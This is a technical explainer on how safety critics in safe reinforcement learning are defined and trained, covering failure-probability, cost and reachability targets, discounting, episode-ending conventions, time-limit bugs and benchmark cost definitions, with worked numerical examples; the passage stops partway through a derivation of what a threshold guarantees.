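# Choosing what a safety critic predicts in reinforcement learning

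## What a safety critic is and what it can be asked to predict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. Errors are harmless in a video game, but on a robot, in a chemical plant or in traffic they can damage equipment and injure people. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that tries to reduce this harm while still allowing the agent to learn.

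A safety critic, a standard tool in safe reinforcement learning, is a learned function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns one number for how dangerous the action is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers safety critics in the same chapter as shields, action masks and recovery policies. The number has to reflect future danger as well as present danger, because danger usually sets in before anything has visibly gone wrong. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. The states that count as violations, here the crash itself, form the failure set. The safe set contains only the states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. It is smaller than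 the set of all states outside the failure set, because it excludes states like the car's, where failure has not happened yet but is unavoidable.

The designer of a safety critic chooses what its output means. Researchers have trained critics to predict the probability of eventual failure, the discounted sum of future costs, or the worst safety margin the system will reach. All of these are called "safety critics", so an output of 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing which quantity the critic predicts.

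### States, values and backups

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has states $s$, actions $a$ and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions, often with some randomness. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include whatever determines the danger. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) describes a storage tank controller whose only input was the time. This input did not distinguish a nearly full tank from a half-empty one, so the risk at a given time depended on how much liquid the controller had already let out. Geibel and Wysotzki restored the Markov property by adding the past actions to the state.

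Suppose each step brings a cost $c_t$. The discounted sum of costs is

$$c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of each later step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a cost ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. A value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected size of this sum when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. An action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ does the same but fixes the first action, and that is the form a critic takes.

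Nobody has to wait for the whole future to play out in order to learn $Q$. The sum from now on equals the cost now plus $\gamma$ times the sum from the next step on, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where the average runs over next states $s'$ and the policy's next actions $a'$. As a training rule this is a Bellman backup: it sets the critic's target from the current signal and the critic's own value one step later. Learning from one's own later estimate in this way is bootstrapping. Say the critic scores the present state and action at 0.20, nothing bad happens, and it scores the next state and action at 0.50. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.45$. A temporal-difference update moves the old score part of the way there. With a learning rate of 0.1 it becomes $0.20 + 0.1 \times (0.45 - 0.20) = 0.225$.

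Over many transitions, this backup passes information about a failure backwards, from the crash to the state before it, and then to the state before that. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) explains why a safety critic needs the backup. An ordinary classifier could label single states as failed or not failed, but predicting later failure requires linking states across time steps. The paper's critic is a neural network trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the backup target, which uses a delayed copy of the network to estimate the next-step value.

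### The veto loop

A safety critic scores each action the policy proposes before the agent takes it. The software then compares the score with a threshold and lets the action go ahead if the score is at or below it. Designers have several options for handling actions that score above the threshold.

One option is to hand control to a second policy for a step. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy only to maximize reward and a recovery policy to pick actions with low critic scores. Whenever the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. If the task policy then learns from the action the robot actually took, it gets no feedback on its own proposal and may keep making it. *Recovery RL* therefore records each outcome with the action the task policy proposed.

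Srinivasan and colleagues don't use a second policy. Their system draws several candidate actions, discards those the critic scores too high, and samples from the rest, favoring actions the policy makes more likely. If every candidate scores too high, it takes the one with the lowest score. In their experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot, but it earned little further reward in that episode. They also use the critic to penalize the policy during training. The policy's objective includes a term that falls as the critic's score rises, and training adjusts the term's weight (a Lagrange multiplier). The policy therefore learns to propose fewer actions that have to be discarded.

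Control engineers use a related arrangement called the least-restrictive safety filter. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes it, a safety controller overrides the normal one only when the system is at risk of leaving the safe set.

The choice of threshold affects how much risk the agent takes. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a simulated walker that could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between lava pits or by a long detour. With a threshold of 0.05 it took the detour, and with 0.2 it took the bridge, even though random noise disturbed its steps. A veto can also reduce violations while the critic is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a critic that predicted the probability of a violation screened multi-step manoeuvres on a simulated map with a school and a military zone to avoid. When the critic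 was learned from scratch during the task, cumulative violations were 87% and 83% lower than with the two baselines that also solved the task consistently. With a critic trained beforehand, they were close to zero.

### Three targets and one threshold

Thananjeyan and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. Suppose the carton is open, and that milk spills whenever it tilts more than half a radian (about 29 degrees) from upright.

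- A failure-probability critic predicts the chance that the carton will ever lean past the spilling angle.
- A cost critic predicts the expected discounted sum of costs, for instance one unit for every time step in which milk runs out.
- A reachability critic predicts the worst margin along the way, where the margin is the carton's lean minus the spilling angle: above zero in a spill, and further below zero the more upright the carton.

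(Many papers from control theory use the opposite sign and give safe states positive values. Their formulas appear here flipped, so that a higher value always means more danger.)

If the threshold is 0.1 in each case, the failure-probability critic permits any action that leads to a spill in at most one attempt in ten. This interpretation requires the critic's output to be a true probability. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that their critic equals the true probability of a violation if the discount factor is 1, given that an episode ends at its first violation. With a smaller discount factor, the critic instead outputs what *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) calls "discounted risk".

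For the cost critic, 0.1 is an expected cost, so you can't infer the probability of a spill from it. Without discounting, and at a cost of 1 per step, a one-in-ten chance of a one-step spill and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a ten-step spill both have an expected cost of 0.1. If the designer doubles the cost per step, the same threshold permits half as much spilling. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists the need for tuning or prior familiarity with the environment to choose the threshold as a drawback of this approach.

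For the reachability critic, a threshold of 0.1 is an angle, a tenth of a radian past the point where the carton spills. An action can pass even when the critic predicts that the carton will lean that far and is certain to spill. The natural threshold is zero, or somewhat below zero to leave a buffer. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses a reachability critic to filter the actions of a robot with a learned model of its surroundings, leaves the size of that buffer to the user. The number also depends on the unit, since 0.1 degrees is a much smaller angle than 0.1 radians.

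### Where the targets came from

These targets come from separate literatures, and the early papers are easy to misclassify because several refer to worst cases and several use a maximum. It helps to check how each paper combines costs over time and, separately, how it handles randomness.

Summed cost comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, which later papers usually trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the aim as minimising one cost while keeping other costs under set limits. The book uses the expected sum of costs over time. Its table of contents lists linear programs, dynamic programming and Lagrangian methods. Geibel and Wysotzki note that this kind of dynamic programming needs a known model of the system. Methods for learning the cost value from experience came from reinforcement learning.

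Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, is the one most likely to mislead. Heger's algorithm, $\hat{Q}$-learning, minimises the worst-case total discounted cost. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out the update for rewards, and turned into costs it reads

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; c + \gamma \min_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right).$$

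The rule takes the maximum of the old estimate and the latest outcome, so the maximum is over chance outcomes, and costs still add up over time. This makes it a pessimistic cost critic, not an ancestor of critics that predict the worst margin. Heger's example shows the appeal of this pessimism. One policy earns $311 + 2\gamma$ on average but can fall to $44 + 2\gamma$, while another always earns $310 + 2\gamma$. The rule's weakness is that the maximum lets an estimate rise but never fall. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated walk near a cliff with random slips, and found it extremely pessimistic.

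Failure probability as a prediction target comes from Geibel and Wysotzki, who define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state. They considered giving errors a large negative reward instead, but objected that this leaves the size of the risk unknown. They also thought it wrong to weigh an explosion against a chemical plant's yield when lives are at stake. Formally, they learn an expected sum of costs with a discount factor of 1. The cost signal equals 1 exactly once if the run enters an error state and is 0 otherwise, so the sum is either 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of entering an error state.

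Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked on gas turbines, where high power output can set off a damaging hum in the combustion chamber. Many turbine states look fine by their current reward and yet lead inevitably to damage. Their "safety function" estimates the lowest single reward that will follow if the agent takes an action and then hands over to a cautious backup policy. They did not bootstrap it. They recorded the lowest reward seen after each action and fitted a function to those records. The Bellman equation in the paper serves to train the backup policy, and with rewards turned into costs it is

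$$Q(s,a) = \max_{s'} \max\left[c,\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

This quantity takes the worst case over random outcomes and the worst moment over time, without summing or discounting. It therefore belongs with the reachability critics, although later papers often cite it alongside the probability of failure.

Reachability analysis comes from control theory. It computes the set of states from which a system cannot escape failure, even with the best control, by solving a partial differential equation (the Hamilton–Jacobi equation) over the whole state space. The equation's solution is the worst margin. Where disturbances matter, the analysis treats them as the moves of an adversary rather than as chance. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of grid-based methods at about six. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues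 (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, applied the worst-margin target to learned critics. Their largest example, a simulated running robot, had 18 variables.

### Contraction and fixed points

Hans and colleagues remark that dynamic programming yields a "(non-trivial)" solution to their equation. The equation also has trivial solutions, because any constant at least as large as the largest possible cost satisfies it. A critic with such a solution would score every action in every state as equally terrible.

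A smaller case shows what goes wrong. A robot stands on a flat floor where nothing ever happens, so the state repeats forever at zero cost and the backup is just $V \leftarrow \gamma V$. Start from two guesses, 0 for safe and 1 for doomed:

- With $\gamma = 0.9$, the guesses 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.9, then 0 and 0.81, then 0 and 0.729.
- With $\gamma = 1$, the guesses 0 and 1 become 0 and 1, then 0 and 1, then 0 and 1.

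A fixed point is a value function that the backup leaves unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the only fixed point is 0, and every initial guess converges to it because the backup is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value functions closer together. Here, each round shrinks the gap by a tenth. With $\gamma = 1$, every number is a fixed point, so a critic that starts out scoring the robot as doomed will never change that score.

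Castellano and colleagues prove a general version of this for undiscounted critics that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" in deterministic systems. One fixed point marks everything unsafe, and each of the others marks out a region in which some policy can stay safely forever. They steered their network away from the useless all-unsafe solution by training it partly on states known in advance to be safe. Geibel and Wysotzki relied instead on episodes ending. At a discount factor of 1, convergence is still possible if every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Their tank task always stopped after 16 steps, but the standing robot's task never ends.

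Most later work used discounting instead. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, showed that the numerical solution to a discounted version of the reachability problem is the unique fixed point of a contraction. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the discounted equation of 2019 gives a contraction, while the undiscounted one does not.

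Discounting makes the critic less accurate, and Castellano and colleagues object that designers must then compensate with conservative thresholds. If a critic predicts discounted failure probability with $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure that is certain to happen in 22 steps scores $0.9^{22}$, about 0.098, so a threshold of 0.1 misses it. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the same failure scores about 0.80, but the contraction is much weaker. In the standing-robot example, the gap between the two guesses takes 459 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its original size, instead of 44.

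## Defining the failure signal and what happens after failure

The backups so far assume a failure signal at each step and a rule for what happens after a failure. The designer has to supply both before choosing a critic. A different rule can change a critic's output a hundredfold, even if the robot, its policy and the failure signal stay the same.

### Failure indicators and margins

The failure signal can be an indicator, which is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, or a graded margin like the milk carton's. An indicator only requires a person or sensor to detect spilt milk, while a margin requires knowing the spilling angle and measuring the carton's lean at every step.

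Srinivasan and colleagues argue that people can easily recognise a fallen robot or a dropped object but struggle to write formal constraints that capture these states. They add that badly written constraints can hinder learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues also use indicators, because they consider them easier to provide than shaped costs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, show how much work a margin can take. Their humanoid robot had to keep its balance and avoid moving balls. They computed a balance margin from the robot's height and orientation, then took the largest of that margin, a distance term and a contact term. With $d$ the distance to the ball and $d_{\min}$ a chosen clearance, the distance term is

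$$\frac{d_{\min}-d}{d_{\min}}, \quad \text{clipped to lie between } -1 \text{ and } 0.$$

The distance term is $-1$ when the ball is at least two clearances away, rises to 0 at one clearance, and stays at 0 when the ball is closer. The contact term jumps from $-1$ to 1 when the ball hits. So the margin changes gradually only between two clearances and one. On the physical robot, the team also needed a motion-capture system to track the robot and the ball.

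This effort is useful because a margin carries information before anything has failed. Suppose a robot takes the carton out of the fridge 1,000 times without a spill. The indicator is 0 throughout, so a critic that outputs 0 for every action fits the data perfectly. The margin distinguishes an attempt with a peak lean of 0.1 radians (worst margin $-0.4$) from one with a peak lean of 0.45 (worst margin $-0.05$). A critic trained on indicators needs examples of failure, so Srinivasan and colleagues first train theirs where failures are tolerable, and Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recorded violations.

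A margin doesn't replace the backup, though. If it measures only distance, the speeding car one metre from the wall has the same margin as a car parked there.

Some graded signals measure only how severe a violation is, whereas a margin also measures how close a safe state is to a violation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, offers two costs for speeding: a fixed cost whenever the speed $v$ exceeds the limit $\tau$, and a "hinge" cost proportional to $\max(0, v-\tau)$. The hinge cost distinguishes mild from severe speeding, but both costs are zero at or below the limit. The margin $v-\tau$ also distinguishes a robot just under the limit from one standing still.

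When nobody can write a formula for a failure, robots that act from camera images often use a learned margin. *When World Models Lie* describes the usual method, in which people label observations as failed or not and a classifier trained on those labels supplies the margin. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that such a margin makes a near-discrete jump at the boundary of the failure set, so it has much of the indicator's weakness. With a smoother margin, the paper's safety filter could distinguish safer actions from riskier ones, and it scored roughly half of the sampled actions as less safe. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) likewise replaces a classifier with an unbounded signed function, because its slope still gives a planner the direction toward safety.

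A learned margin can be smooth and still be wrong. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that the resulting safety assurance holds only relative to the data used to train the classifier and the robot's learned world model.

### Rescaling a margin

If the designer multiplies a margin by 10, zero still separates safe from unsafe, but a buffer of 0.2 has to become a buffer of 2. Any increasing function $g$ with $g(0)=0$ also keeps zero as the boundary. The worst moment of a trajectory remains the worst, so without randomness or discounting, a worst margin of $V$ becomes $g(V)$. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses such a function, replacing a classifier output $\ell$ with $\tanh(0.1\,\ell)$ to make training smoother. Outputs of $-1$, $-10$ and $-30$ become about $-0.10$,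 $-0.76$ and $-0.995$. A buffer of 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to about 5.5 on the old one, and very safe states become almost indistinguishable.

With discounting, rescaling can even change which states count as safe. The discounted backup for the worst margin, as Chen and colleagues write it, has the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell + \gamma \max(\ell, V'),$$

where $\ell$ is the margin now and $V'$ is the value one step later. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, a margin of $-10$ now, and a permanent violation of size 1 from the next step on. The target is $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$, which counts as safe. Now apply $\tanh(0.1\,\ell)$ first. The margins become $-0.76$ and $0.10$, and the target is $-0.076 + 0.090 = 0.014$, which counts as unsafe. The squashing shrank the large safe margin by more than it shrank the small violation.

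### Three conventions for what follows a failure

Let $c_t$ be the failure indicator at step $t$, and let the time to failure $T$ be the number of steps until the system first enters the failure set, or infinity if it never does. The discounted sum of indicators depends on what the designer assumes about the steps after $T$.

**The episode ends.** Only the term at $t = T$ is nonzero, so the sum is $\gamma^T$, or 0 if failure never comes. Its average is

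$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T].$$

Thananjeyan and colleagues note that ending the episode is equivalent to moving the system to a state where it stays forever without violating anything, so a robot lying on its back counts as safe from then on. This is harmless as long as the fall itself has already produced a failure signal of 1.

**Failure is absorbing.** The system never leaves the failure set, and it pays 1 at every step:

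$$\gamma^T + \gamma^{T+1} + \gamma^{T+2} + \dots = \gamma^T(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

The average is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]/(1-\gamma)$. That is 100 times the previous value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 times at $\gamma = 0.999$, so changing the discount factor also changes the critic's unit.

**The episode continues.** The system may recover and may fail again, and the sum counts every violating step:

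$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right].$$

A single violation that starts at $T$ and lasts $k$ steps contributes $\gamma^T(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With $k=1$, this equals the value when failure ends the episode, and as $k$ grows, it approaches the value for absorbing failure.

The table applies a threshold of 0.5 to three situations, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and any violation starting ten steps from now. The violation's actual length matters only if the episode continues.

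| Situation | Episode ends | Failure is absorbing | Episode continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain violation, lasting 1 step | 0.90, veto | 90.4, veto | 0.90, veto |
| 5% chance of a violation lasting 1 step | 0.045, allow | 4.5, veto | 0.045, allow |
| 5% chance of a violation lasting 50 steps | 0.045, allow | 4.5, veto | 1.79, veto |

If failure is absorbing, the threshold of 0.5 rules out any action with more than about a 0.55% chance of failing ten steps later. Multiplying the threshold by 100 would restore the decisions in the first column, because the two conventions differ only by a constant factor.

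No such conversion exists for episodes that continue after failure. In those episodes, the 5% chance of a long violation scores higher than the certainty of a short one, whereas the other conventions score the certain short violation higher. The right ranking depends on the task. Duration matters for an overheating motor, but a drone that hits the ground has usually done all its damage in the first step.

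### Cutting off the future after a failure

To train a critic under the convention that the episode ends, both Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues use the backup

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

In a safe state, $c = 0$ and the target is the discounted next value, as usual. In a failure state, $c = 1$, so the factor $(1-c)$ removes the next value and the target is 1. The critic therefore doesn't count failures after the first, and its targets stay between 0 and 1 as long as the network's outputs do.

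Without the factor, the target in a failure state is $1 + \gamma Q(s',a')$. If the recorded next state is the same failure state, the value satisfies $Q = 1 + \gamma Q$, which gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the robot gets up again in the data, the critic learns the value for episodes that continue after failure. The same code can therefore learn either value, depending on what the data contain after a failure.

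### Time limits are not safe endings

Training episodes usually stop after a fixed number of steps, even when the task has no end. A robot still upright at step 1,000 might have fallen at step 1,001. Many programs use a single "done" flag for both time limits and real endings, and multiply the next state's value by $(1 - \text{done})$, which sets the future value to zero in both cases. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call treating the two alike "a common mistake".

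Most users of Gym, a standard interface between learning programs and simulated tasks, made the mistake of treating the two endings as identical, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. In July 2022 the foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a popular learning algorithm) and found that only one handled the endings correctly. Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, return separate flags, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for an outside cut-off. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct factor as $(1 - \text{terminated})$.

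This bug always makes a safety critic underestimate risk, because a future value of zero means perfect safety. Suppose a motor warms by one degree per step and fails at 100 degrees. Training episodes start at a random whole-degree temperature from 0 to 99 and stop after 20 steps. At any temperature from 19 degrees up, one recorded step in twenty is the last before the time limit, and the bug sets its target to zero. A critic trained on squared error learns the average target, so each step back from the failure multiplies the value by $0.95 \times 0.99 = 0.9405$ instead of 0.99.

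| Steps until certain failure | Correct value | Value with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the correct critic flags the motor at every temperature, since even a motor at 0 degrees scores 0.37. With the bug, the critic flags it only in the last 37 steps. In this example the bug acts as an extra discount factor of $1 - 1/L$, where $L$ is the episode length, so longer episodes reduce its effect.

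But correct code can't make up for missing data. If every episode starts at 0 degrees and stops after 80 steps, the data contains no failures. The buggy critic then learns a value of zero everywhere. The correct backup relies on the critic's estimate at 80 degrees, which no later observation corrects, so the designer needs some episodes that start hotter. Chen and colleagues face a related problem when they label finite recordings to evaluate their critics. They assume that a robot that ends an episode safely will stay safe, and they acknowledge that this can bias the labels.

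Two experiments on ordinary reward learning, neither of which measured a safety critic, give some idea of how much the handling of time limits matters. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), handling them correctly greatly reduced the critic's error and raised a legged robot's total reward by roughly 10 to 20%. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and with correct handling it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

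A few cases need more care than the flags alone provide:

- Some tasks really do end at a fixed time, like Geibel and Wysotzki's 16-step tank task. The time limit is then a true ending, and the critic needs the remaining time as an input.
- Gymnasium gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. If leaving the area is the failure the critic should predict, the designer has to set $c = 1$ there.
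- Episodes can terminate for reasons other than failure, such as success. The robot-learning library mjlab has termination functions for falls, but also one for invalid numbers in the physics simulation. The failure indicator therefore needs its own field in the data.
- Some software resets the environment automatically. OmniSafe's *Safety Gymnasium Environment* warns that the observation returned at the end of an episode is already the first one of the next, and that the true last observation is stored separately. Code that misses this scores the end of a risky episode by the safety of a fresh start.

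### What the benchmarks do

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used collection of simulated safety tasks. In its navigation tasks, the episode continues after a violation. In the *Goal* task, for example, a robot drives to a series of targets, and entering a hazard zone adds cost. The task's current documentation lists truncation after 1,000 steps as the only way for an episode to end. Each step's cost is either 0 or 1 by default, according to the *BaseTask* documentation. The code example in *Basic Usage* receives the cost separately from the two flags that mark the end of an episode and sums it without discounting.

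Violations in these tasks can therefore be frequent. Ji and colleagues report that a simulated car trained without a safety constraint on the harder Goal level had an average cost of about 216 per episode. Each violating step costs one unit and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the car spent more than a fifth of the episode in violation. Their experiments set the cost limit at 25, or 2.5% of the steps. If episodes ended at the first violation, no episode could cost more than 1, and every policy would meet the limit. A designer can still train a failure-probability critic for these tasks by putting the factor $(1-c)$ in the backup, even though the simulation continues after a violation.

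The definition of failure can also differ between versions of a benchmark, in which case critics trained on different versions predict different events. For Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, which set a speed limit, the 2023 paper describes the cost as the robot's speed, while the current page gives a cost of 1 above the limit and 0 otherwise. According to the same page, the limit rose from 0.37 to 0.74 between versions for the one-legged hopper and fell from 2.35 to 1.41 for the humanoid.

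The safe reinforcement learning library MASA aggregates the same 0-or-1 labels in another way. Its tutorial, *Constraints Tour*, contrasts a constraint on the summed cost with "probabilistic safety", its name for a limit on the fraction of unsafe steps. Neither the sum nor the fraction is the probability of ever failing. Ten unsafe steps add up to 10 in an episode of any length, but they are 1% of a 1,000-step episode and 50% of a 20-step one.

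Tomilin and colleagues mix the conventions in their *CRAX* benchmark. An episode continues when a robot enters a hazard zone but ends when a walking robot loses its balance. A fall adds a terminal cost in the Pathway task, where a robot has to step around hazards, but not in the speed-limit task. Suppose a humanoid in the speed-limit task exceeds the limit at every step, at a cost of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. Its discounted cost is 100 if it keeps running forever, but only 9.6 if it falls after ten steps. A cost critic trained on this signal would score the fall as roughly ten times safer, and only the lost reward would discourage the robot from falling.

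## Predicting the probability of failure

A threshold on a failure-probability critic limits the chance of failure only if the critic doesn't discount, and most published critics of this kind do. With the settings in the best-known papers, the critic's output depends at least as much on how soon a failure happens as on how likely it is.

### The backup without a discount

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability that the system is in the failure set now or enters it later, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. In a failure state this probability is 1, and in any other state it is the average of the same quantity one step on:

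$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, reach the same equation by deriving the probability of never failing instead of the probability of failure. They give each step a 1 if it is safe and a 0 if it is a failure, and multiply these numbers over the whole future. The product is 1 if the system never fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of never failing. Taking the first factor out of the product gives the backup.

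This derivation shows that the failure probability satisfies the equation, but other functions may satisfy it too. The failure probability is the smallest non-negative solution. If we start with $Q = 0$ everywhere and apply the backup $n$ times, $Q$ becomes the probability of failing by step $n-1$. As $n$ grows, these values increase towards the probability of ever failing. Any non-negative solution is at or above the starting value of zero. The backup preserves this order and leaves the solution unchanged, so the solution is at or above every value in the sequence, and therefore at or above the failure probability.

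The larger solutions come from places where nothing happens. Suppose an action at a junction leads to a crash with probability 0.3 and to a parking bay with probability 0.7. The parked robot stays in the bay forever, so any value for the bay satisfies the equation, as with the standing robot earlier. The junction's value is $0.3 + 0.7\,Q_{\text{bay}}$:

| Value of the bay | Value of the action at the junction |
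|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

An error in the bay thus spreads to every action that leads there. The designer can't see the problem in the training error, because every row of the table satisfies the backup exactly.

One remedy is to treat arrival in the bay as a true ending, which fixes its future value at zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* applies the same idea to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. If $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the manoeuvre ends on reaching $s'$, its backup, flipped to score danger, is

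$$Q = c + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s')\right],$$

where $c$ is now the chance that the current step is unsafe. The paper proves that if no manoeuvre lasts longer than $N$ steps, there is only one solution, and the backup reaches it within $N$ rounds from any starting values between 0 and 1. The critic needs no discount factor, since the chance of continuing plays that part. But its score covers only the current manoeuvre. A car that arrives unharmed at an intersection with no safe way out has completed a safe manoeuvre.

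### Thresholds that make a policy oscillate

*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021), a paper for the Multi-Objective Decision Making workshop, states that a failure probability "cannot be discounted" if it is to ensure safety. It then shows that using an undiscounted critic with a threshold can make learning cycle without converging.

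Their example is a row of four cells: a pit, two ordinary cells and a goal. In the cell beside the pit, the agent chooses left or right, and it moves the way it chose with probability 0.7 and the opposite way with probability 0.3. In the next cell it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves back to the cell beside the pit. The agent loses one unit of reward at every step, so it prefers to go left, because the episode then ends sooner, though usually in the pit. The threshold on the failure probability is 0.85.

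| Choice now | Chance of the pit if it goes right on later visits | Chance of the pit if it goes left on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Right | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Suppose the current policy is to go right. Going left then scores 0.82, which is under the threshold, and it earns more reward, so the learner switches to left. But now the agent will also go left on later visits, so the score rises to 0.89, which is over the threshold, and the learner has to switch back. This repeats forever. The score of 0.82 is the correct probability of failure for going left once and then always right, but the learner never adopts that policy.

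The cycle can also occur when the failure signal is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two scores for going left become 0.76 and 0.82, and a threshold of 0.8 produces the same cycle. Lee and colleagues attribute the instability to their requirement that the policy be deterministic and the best one in every state, subject to the threshold.

Their remedy starts from the probability of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on any later choice. The algorithm then computes the probability for two steps, three steps and so on. An action stays available only if it passes the threshold at every horizon. They compared this with ordinary dynamic programming on a grid beside a cliff, where half of all moves went in a random direction. For a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, the ordinary method estimated that its policy was safe when it wasn't, and its values never converged.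 The new method, with a horizon of 15 steps, had neither problem, but it needs a model of the environment and tends to be overly cautious.

### Discounting as a random clock

Discounting removes the surplus solutions:

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

The parking bay's value must now be zero, and the backup's only solution is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, the value derived earlier for episodes that end at the first failure. The action at the junction scores $0.3\gamma$, which is 0.297 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.21 at $\gamma = 0.7$.

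Li and colleagues prove that the discounted value is still a probability, but of a different event. If a clock stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, regardless of what the robot does, it is still running after $T$ steps with probability $\gamma^T$. So $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ is the probability that the robot fails before the clock stops. The clock runs for $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 99 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2.3 at $\gamma = 0.7$.

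They also prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the true failure probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The later failures occur, the closer $\gamma$ must be to 1 for the approximation to be accurate. A failure that is certain to occur in 1,000 steps has a discounted value of 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.90 at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

In a system without randomness, the discounted value of an event depends only on how long the event takes to occur. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a desirable event, safe arrival at a target. With a discount factor $\beta$, the value is $\beta^N$ if the system arrives after $N$ steps and 0 if it never does, so the fastest successful policy has the highest value. When the event is a failure, a policy that minimises the value will delay the failure for as long as it can.

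Discounting can lead to bad choices when outcomes are random. Suppose $\gamma = 0.7$ and the robot has two options. The first leads to a certain crash in 20 steps and scores $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. The second has a 1% chance of a crash on the next step, is safe after that, and scores 0.007. A recovery policy trained to minimise the critic's output would choose the certain crash.

### What a threshold guarantees

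Suppose an action passes a threshold $\varepsilon$, so that $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] \le \varepsilon$. Every future in which the system fails within $n$ steps contributes at least $\gamma^n$ to that average, weighted by its probability. So

$$\gamma^n\,P(T \le n) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] \;\le\; \varepsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(T \le n) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^n}.$$

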